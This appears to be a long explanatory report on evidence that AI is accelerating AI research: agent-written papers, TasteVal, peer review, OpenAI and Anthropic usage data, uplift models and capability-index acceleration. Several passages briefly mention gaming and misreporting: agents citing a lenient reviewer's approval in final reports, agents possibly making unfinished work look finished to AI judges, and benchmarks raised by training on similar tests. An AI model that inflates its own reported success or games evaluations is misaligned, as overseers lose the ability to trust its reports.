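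The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but the agents had done the engineering well. They used hundreds of GPU-hours without trouble, and one of them worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. The agents' literature reviews impressed the authors, and their first hypotheses were close to the ones the authors had started with.

The agents then tested those hypotheses on small, often hand-made datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, so giving up quickly left it with its weakest one. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those didn't work, concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

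The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of their own model that saw only the finished paper. In dozens of rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. This could have lowered the agents' scores by a point or so, but it probably doesn't explain the rejections, since the AI reviewers raised many of the same complaints. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways.

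Two questions are a very small sample. Both required an original contribution, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on such research. If most of that development consists of improving results on known measures, agents could speed it up a great deal without being able to write a good paper.

### Choosing the next experiment

An agent can fail at open-ended research because it chooses bad experiments or because it carries out good ones badly. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated the two by splitting the work between two AI models:

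1. The model under test, the Researcher, gets a problem and a score to improve. One example, which was not part of the final test, is to pick the best tenth of a large pool of web text in nine languages for training a small model.
2. The Researcher describes an experiment in words. It may not write or run the code.
3. A second model, the Coder, carries out the experiment and reports what happened, without interpreting it or suggesting what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8.
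4. The Researcher reads the report and chooses the next experiment. This continues until it has used 40 hours on one H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, to play the Researcher with the same Coder and budgets. At least two experts tried each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the human standard. The final score came from hidden test data, so a model could gain little by searching for results that scored well by chance on the data it could see.

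Their main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

A small improvement in score can raise the multiplier a lot, so a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that the results were 2.3 times as good. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score in 10 hours and needs another 30 for the rest. A model that reaches 95% after 40 hours has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. A slightly better model that matches the expert's final score after 20 hours has a multiplier of 40/20, or 2. Its multiplier is eight times as high, but its final score is only about 5% better. This may partly explain why the models' final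 scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

The experts were still better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

None of the models invented anything either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submissions by originality, and all the components were already in the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs gave the same result. The experts' submissions were also mostly combinations of known methods, so 40 chip-hours may be too little to invent much.

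AI systems can sometimes beat people using known methods. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that improved a chip routine used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, by more than 15% over the best human versions. The experts who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

### Why the results point different ways

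By TasteVal's measure, the best model is already better than the experts at running a series of experiments. In Epoch AI's study, the better of two models got 15% of the way to a human result. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Epoch AI's study | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Everything from the idea to the write-up | Chose experiments and interpreted the results |
| What counted as success | A new method with as large a gain as SDPO's | The experts' score, reached with less compute by any permitted method |
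| Human standard | A published invention | The best of at least two experts with 40 chip-hours |
| Compute per attempt | 3,000 GPU-hours | 40 GPU-hours |
| Best result | GPT-5.6 Sol, 15% of the gain | Claude Opus 5.5, 2.3 times as efficient |

The biggest difference is probably the human standard used for comparison. SDPO is in the literature because it worked, while most research ideas don't. If Epoch AI had given ten human teams the same starting point and the same 3,000 GPU-hours, most of them would probably have fallen short of SDPO too. Epoch AI's result shows that these models could not reliably produce a publishable invention on demand, which is a weaker claim than that they are worse than a typical researcher.

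TasteVal also tested newer models, which can be only part of the explanation. Claude Opus 4.8, the model whose papers Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal (interval 0.45 to 1.78). It was about as efficient as the best experts at choosing experiments for a fixed problem, but it couldn't turn an open question into a decent paper. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it also did the coding, so taking that job away made little difference.

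A clearly defined score seems to matter more. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that didn't show the model its scores or exactly how they were calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores.

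Both models sensibly responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that it thought would resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Designing a good test is a large part of open-ended research, and TasteVal normally provides the model with one.

### Choosing the question

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. An AI model wrote the proposals and experienced researchers rated them. The test used 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong views. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With so few pairs, the margin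 of error on Fable 5's result is about ten percentage points either way, so it may be barely better than guessing.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used many more examples and no panel of judges. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI, and compared the proposals with the papers published in those areas in 2026. The models were good at finding the broad directions that researchers pursued, but much worse at finding the specific approaches.

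This is a clever way to deal with the shortage of experts, but it measures agreement with other researchers, who can all be wrong. A dull but fashionable proposal would outscore a brilliant one that nobody else had thought of. The 2026 papers may also be in newer models' training data. Zhong and colleagues plan to avoid this by scoring new proposals against future papers.

### AI-written papers in peer review

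Scientific conferences already review open-ended research, so some developers have submitted AI-written papers to them. The best-known example is the AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and its academic partners. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the first version, which generated ideas, designed experiments, wrote papers and reviewed them automatically. In 2025, a later version produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR, a major AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

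Nature published a paper on the system in March 2026. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) says the workshop result was the first time a fully AI-written paper passed formal academic review. UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) notes the system works only in computer science so far.

This acceptance was a first, but the bar was fairly low, since the workshop took about 70% of submissions. If each of three papers has a 70% chance, at least one will get in 97% of the time. Acceptance at a main conference would be stronger evidence. In 2025 the company Intology reported such an acceptance for its system Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

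Peer review is also very noisy. NeurIPS, another major AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. A developer can exploit this by submitting many papers and announcing only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

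Careful judging avoids this but takes much more time and money. The graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study needed days for each review, so the study covered only two papers. In TasteVal, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, or about $219,000 for all 24, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) predicts the same problem across science, where agents will produce ideas faster than people can check them.

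AI reviewers would be far cheaper, but so far they are too lenient. R&D World reports that in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agent's self-review mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. One outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

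## What companies record about AI in their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic can also learn how well AI does research by observing how their own staff use it. The tasks are real, so they include complications that benchmarks leave out, and the companies don't have to pay experts to invent them. But the companies don't control which tasks staff give to AI, and they don't know how the work would have gone without it.

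OpenAI's November 2026 report sorts its records into inputs, process and outputs. The same groups work for Anthropic's records:

| Kind of record | Examples | What an increase suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Hours that agents run, spending on them | Staff use AI more | More expensive models, wasteful agents |
| Process | Tasks handed over, share finished without help | Agents need less help | Staff choose easier tasks |
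| Outputs | Code, experiments | Staff produce more | Wordier code, more chips, work of little value |

A research team could double all of these and still not train a better model any sooner, if the extra experiments taught it nothing.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's September report. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is roughly one agent per person running around the clock. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the people worked. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the November report's figure as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, or nearly two agents running around the clock.

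Spending rose faster. At the list prices outside customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, which would come to about $600,000 over a working year. Daily use at the 90th percentile rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson fitted trends to the company's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* and found about the same growth rate.

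These figures show that researchers find agents worth using, but an agent that runs all night without making progress adds as many hours to the total as one that finds a serious bug. Spending can also rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model, or because a new model writes more before it answers.

OpenAI also classified the agents' output by phase of research, using Epoch AI's task list. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. It grew over the year, as did technical help and monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. This is only weak evidence that agents do little of the planning. Planning would be a small share even if they did all of it, because a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence and a training script can run to thousands of lines.

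Some of the best evidence in the September report is that researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often. They post less in one of the main channels for asking other teams, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Nobody had much reason to inflate these numbers, and they reflect time that colleagues saved.

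### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI has an AI classifier, itself an agent, look for evidence of how each task turned out. It sorts the tasks by how long a person would probably need. The September report left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, as well as any point on its graph that rested on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November report used an updated method to estimate how often agents finished without human intervention:

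| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Leaving out uncertain cases can skew the reported success rate. Suppose the classifier labels 40 tasks as successes and 40 as failures, and can't classify another 20. The reported rate would be 50%, but the real rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

A bigger problem is that researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. If a team assigned three serving tasks for every monitoring task, about 39% would succeed, while the reverse proportions would raise that to about 66% with the same agents. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may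 have changed what they delegate. They may also have become more ambitious, in which case the agents have improved more than the table suggests.

The success rates are much lower than one would expect from METR's tests. On METR's tasks, the best models of autumn 2026 can handle work that takes a person about a week. On OpenAI's own tasks, agents succeeded just under 50% of the time even when the work would take a person two to four hours. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a task doesn't count as an unaided success if a researcher steps in, even if the agent would have finished it alone. Much of the rest is probably because METR's tasks are tidier than OpenAI's.

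The rate of improvement looks similar, though. In October, the odds of success were about 37% lower on tasks that take four to eight hours than on those that take two to four. If the odds fell by the same proportion again, agents would have completed about 25% of tasks that take 8 to 16 hours. In March, they completed 23% of tasks a quarter as long. The length of task they could complete at about this rate would therefore have doubled every 3.5 months, compared with METR's 3.6. This is a rough extrapolation from four numbers, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October, but it fits the view that untidy work is harder by a roughly constant factor.

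Anthropic keeps similar records, in which a Claude model judges whether a coding session clearly succeeded without the user having to correct it. On the most open-ended tasks, Anthropic reports a success rate of 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

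Anthropic's 76% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI groups them by how long they take. AI judges may also be too lenient, as AI reviewers have been with research papers. If the judges are equally lenient every month, the trend would still be roughly right, but newer agents might also be better at making unfinished work look finished.

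Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a measure of the share of AI research and development that AI leads. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they take, so the figure may give little weight to quick but important decisions. Some of the ratings also come from Claude.

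### Anthropic's two research tests

Anthropic also tests each new Claude model by asking it to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

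Anthropic points out that the result depends heavily on how slow the starting code is. In METR's version of the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already been improving the code for almost two years, Claude Opus 4.8 made training only about 1.5% faster. Anthropic's test is good for comparing Claude models with each other, but its result doesn't mean that real training could run 52 times as fast.

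The other test measures research judgement. Anthropic looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models then read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

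Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people did badly, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that when it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every moment were one of these two kinds, researchers would have to go wrong more than two thirds of the time for Claude to win more than half overall. Claude could more realistically provide a second opinion when an investigation seems stuck, although someone would first have to notice that it's stuck.

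### More code and more experiments

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably conservative, because the system that tracks authorship misses some of Claude's work and the code not credited to Claude includes some that other programs generated automatically.

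A high share of code written by Claude doesn't by itself show that engineers get more done. If Claude wrote all the code but engineers spent as long directing and checking it as they would have spent writing it, they would gain nothing. Code per person is more informative. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and was eight times the baseline in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another, but because code per person was flat through 2024, the difference matters little unless the second baseline includes 2025.

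Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Some of the new code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were clearly useful, but counting them as four years of research saved would be a mistake, because nobody would have spent four years on them.

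Epoch AI has tried measuring code by how long it would take a person to write. Three AI models read a description of each change and a sample of the code, then estimate the hours of work, and Epoch AI uses the middle estimate. This estimate should be harder to inflate with wordy code than a line count, but it doesn't show whether the change was worth making.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per person running them at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company's records began in January 2025, even though OpenAI had paused some training that summer. The company's computing power also grew a lot over that period, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

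Ideas are closer to research progress than experiments are, and experiments are closer than code. In OpenAI's interviews for the November report, staff credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. These recollections are hard to check, and someone who had an idea while talking with an agent may not know how to divide the credit.

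### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Researchers also read, plan and interpret results, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate what the increase in code implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output. He concluded that coding agents alone had probably raised uplift above two at Anthropic. This is his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree.

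He starts from a standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. If AI helps only with code, N stays the same, and an eightfold increase in C multiplies Y by 8^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people tell him is reasonable, so Y grows by a factor of 8^(1/2), or about 2.83. If coding took only a third of researchers' time, the factor would be 8^(1/3) = 2.

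In this model, an uplift above two therefore requires a coding share above one third. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 spent most of their time on engineering and debugging, so a coding share of one half is plausible, though some of that time went to work other than writing code.

The formula also assumes that code can partly substitute for other work. Economists measure how easily one thing substitutes for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula and higher for closer substitutes, such as butter and margarine.

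Substitution would matter a great deal if Anthropic had reported only that coding was eight times as fast. With half of the time spent on coding, the uplift would be 1.8 with no substitution (Amdahl's law), 2.8 at σ = 1, and 4.5 at σ = 2.

However, Anthropic reported how much code people produced, which also depends on how they chose to spend their time. If code can't substitute for other work at all, researchers need the two in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase rules this case out, unless people write code they have no use for. If code substitutes poorly for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so only an enormous speedup can explain eight times as much code. A smaller speedup is enough if code substitutes well, because researchers then spend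 most of their time coding.

Kwa expresses this in two equations:

U = [β g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

U is the researcher uplift, g is the speedup per hour of coding, and M is the increase in code, here 8. With σ = 2 and β = 1/2, the first equation becomes U = (g + 1)/2 and the second becomes g²/U = 8. Solving them gives g = 4.8 and U = 2.9. The table shows Kwa's results for other values of σ, along with the uplift that the same equations give for a coding share of one third:

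| σ | Coding speedup per hour (half share) | Time spent coding with AI (half share) | Uplift (half share) | Uplift (one-third share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 2.01 |

The uplift barely depends on σ, partly because Anthropic's figure for code growth happens to be close to e², or about 7.4, the factor at which the two effects cancel best. The uplift depends much more on the coding share, which Kwa says he is quite unsure about. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after they had agents.

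AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming a much smaller speedup for the high-stakes work. For the mixtures he considers plausible, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

### Whether the extra code is worth as much

These calculations assume that a line of code written in 2026 does as much as a line of the same kind written before 2025, but AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial with software developers, code changes made with AI were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long as those made without it, though this estimate is based on only ten people and much older models. Dividing by 1.83, a rough middle value, would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. With that lower figure, Kwa's model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

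Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and then to eight times. The newer models don't seem to write much wordier code than the ones they replaced, so most of the later increase must have another cause.

However, that cause could be code of little value. Kwa says that people at METR now make things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. If such code takes almost no effort to make with agents, researchers could produce far more of it without much benefit to their research. They may also write more of it because working with agents is fun, whereas Kwa's equations assume that they spend their time on whatever most helps their research.

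Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thinks these problems defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. With a coding share of one half, the uplift would then be about 1.6.

The uplift could also be higher than Kwa calculated, because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's own central estimate of about 2.5 seems reasonable, but Rush's objection is hard to dismiss while nobody outside Anthropic knows what the extra code does.

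AI progress depends on compute as well as on researcher uplift. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speedup equals the uplift raised to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.83 would make progress about 1.77 times as fast. Kwa uses the formula to reconcile his result with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace.

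### Self-reports and experiments

A more direct approach is to ask people how much AI helps them. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of what METR had found a year earlier.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI on each task. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had cut their time by about 20%, but the tasks took them about 20% longer when they could use AI.

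The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI helps. Waiting for an agent may feel easier than writing code, so people can mistake less effort for less time. The trial doesn't show that today's agents slow anyone down, since the models were much weaker and many of the developers had little practice with such tools.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but reported in February 2026 that the results had become unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. If AI halved the time for half of a developer's tasks and made no difference to the rest, and the developer submitted only the rest, the trial would show no benefit. People who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took. The data suggested that developers from the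 first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new participants about 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR thought the true benefit was probably larger.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose reported uplift Kwa puts at around twofold. If they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5, as the developers in the first trial did, the true figure would be about 1.3. The same correction would reduce the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported to about 2.7. But there is no good reason to expect different people using different tools to make the same error, so these calculations mainly show how much the estimates depend on the size of the error.

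For its November report, OpenAI surveyed 101 people and asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, a question that may be harder to answer carelessly. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the headcount answer implies that agents make the remaining people about 1.7 times as productive. The implied gain is smaller if the last people to join a team add less than the first. The trade was hypothetical, so respondents may have offered more than they would really give up.

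It is also a small version of the choice between AI and engineers that defines the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. Most people in OpenAI's survey would stop well before that point, although they were thinking of whole research teams, not just programmers.

Outsiders could settle some of these disagreements if they saw more of the companies' data. METR got extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

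## Whether AI progress itself has sped up

How fast models improve is a more direct test of whether AI progress has sped up than how much code researchers write, because they could write eight times as much code without making the next model any better. The acceleration factor is the present rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period, so a factor of 2 means AI is improving twice as fast as it did then. Calculating it requires one scale for models released at different times. No single benchmark can provide this for long, because benchmarks become saturated.

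### How a capability index works

Epoch AI's solution is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. It uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. An early model and a recent one may have no useful benchmark in common, but they can be compared through models in between that share benchmarks with each.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

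expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its index score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises as models get better. A computer estimates all three from the results of many models on many benchmarks. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

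| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. Choosing other numbers would change every score but not the acceleration factor, because it would multiply the old and new rates by the same amount. However, a curved scale that stretched only the top of the range would make steady progress look like an acceleration. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many index points a year, which is not the same as models becoming useful twice as fast.

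Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, often called AECI. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while hard mathematics counts for more in Epoch AI's. If so, Anthropic's index is probably the better guide to AI research, but outsiders can't run most of its tests.

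### From a trend to an acceleration factor

To measure an acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines that meet at a break date T:

- before T: index = a + b × t
- after T: index = a + b × T + c × (t − T)

Here t is time, b is the old rate, c is the new rate, and the acceleration factor is c/b. If an index rose 15 points in the 18 months before the break and 19 points in the 12 months after it, the rates are 10 and 19 points a year, so the factor is 1.9.

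Different histories can produce that factor. Suppose the underlying rate stayed at 10 points a year, but one unusually large training run added 9 points. The index would gain 19 points that year. If the next year were normal, the two-year gain would be 29 points, and the factor would fall to 1.45. Alternatively, the rate could have climbed steadily from 10 to 28 points a year. The average would again be 19, but progress at the end of the year would be 2.8 times as fast as before the break. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that its method assumes a single break, while real accelerations may be gradual.

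AI progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best index score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. At the time, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures, all except WeirdML. Epoch AI warned that progress might also not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

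### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed study of a more recent acceleration is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR also saw Anthropic's internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and staffing, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models.

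METR found that Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had during an earlier baseline period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. If those dates are right, nearly all of the baseline comes after the 2024 speedup that Epoch AI found, so the new speedup is in addition to that one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025, which would make little difference if progress was steady throughout.

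Other calculations gave different answers:

| Calculation | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with the latest unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without those models | About 1.7 |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |

A factor of 1.1 would be hard to notice, while 2.9 would mean Anthropic was making nearly three years of progress each year. The choice of method therefore adds a lot of uncertainty that the 95% interval for a single method doesn't include. METR's broader judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, and Mowshowitz gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.

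The lower figure for all developers could mean that AI helps Anthropic more than it helps its competitors, or that Anthropic was catching up. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to make about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Todd suggested then that Anthropic was catching up, because it had previously lagged on Epoch AI's index. A company that is behind can copy ideas that the leaders have already tested, so it can improve quickly for a while without doing research any faster.

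### Could the acceleration be an illusion?

An analyst who tries many break dates and keeps the best fit can find a break in a steady but noisy trend. A year of data contains only a few major Claude releases, so one exceptional model can have a big effect on the estimated trend. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. This is much less plausible given the newer unreleased models, which continue the faster trend after Mythos.

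Including unreleased models can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose a company finishes every model two months before releasing it. If an analyst dates the older models by release and the newest by completion, 14 months of progress will seem to have taken 12, so progress will appear to have sped up by a factor of about 1.17. Dating every model the same way avoids this. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration factor only from about 1.7 to 1.9, so most of the measured acceleration was present without them. These models are also relevant to the question because Anthropic's researchers use them.

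Anthropic may also have become better at training models for the kinds of tasks in its index. It wrote many of the tests, and training on thousands of similar exercises would raise the scores even if no test question entered the training data. METR's conclusion partly allows for this because it covers only well-specified tasks. The acceleration could be real on those tasks and much smaller on work like choosing a research direction.

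More compute is the most obvious alternative explanation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at about fourfold a year. But compute was also growing before October 2025, and the old trend already includes the effect of that growth, so compute could explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. METR saw the training compute figures and was confident that faster growth was not the explanation.

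### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Even if progress has clearly sped up, AI may not be the cause. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's help accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

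AI's share plausibly grew. Code per person at Anthropic more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so AI's contribution should have been much smaller at the start. If so, the index should also have kept speeding up during 2026, but a single straight line after October 2025 can't show that.

Some analysts estimate how much AI helps researchers, then calculate how much that should speed up progress. Earlier in the year, Todd did this using an estimate that AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive. That implied progress only about 1.2 times as fast, so he doubted that AI's help explained the jump to Mythos. For overall progress to double in speed, AI would have to make researchers well over twice as productive, because researchers are only one input.

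Staff surveys can't settle which figure is right. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% is too high because it doesn't allow enough for the compute used in research. This is a different objection from the one about training compute. If AI gives researchers more ideas to test, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more chips for testing them. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, which also includes research compute:

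software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

In this formula, L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is research compute. If AI doubles L and Anthropic doubles C, progress becomes twice as fast. Doubling L alone would have made it 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast, so AI accounts for 46% of the increase in speed. Tadepalli's own estimate is also below 50%.

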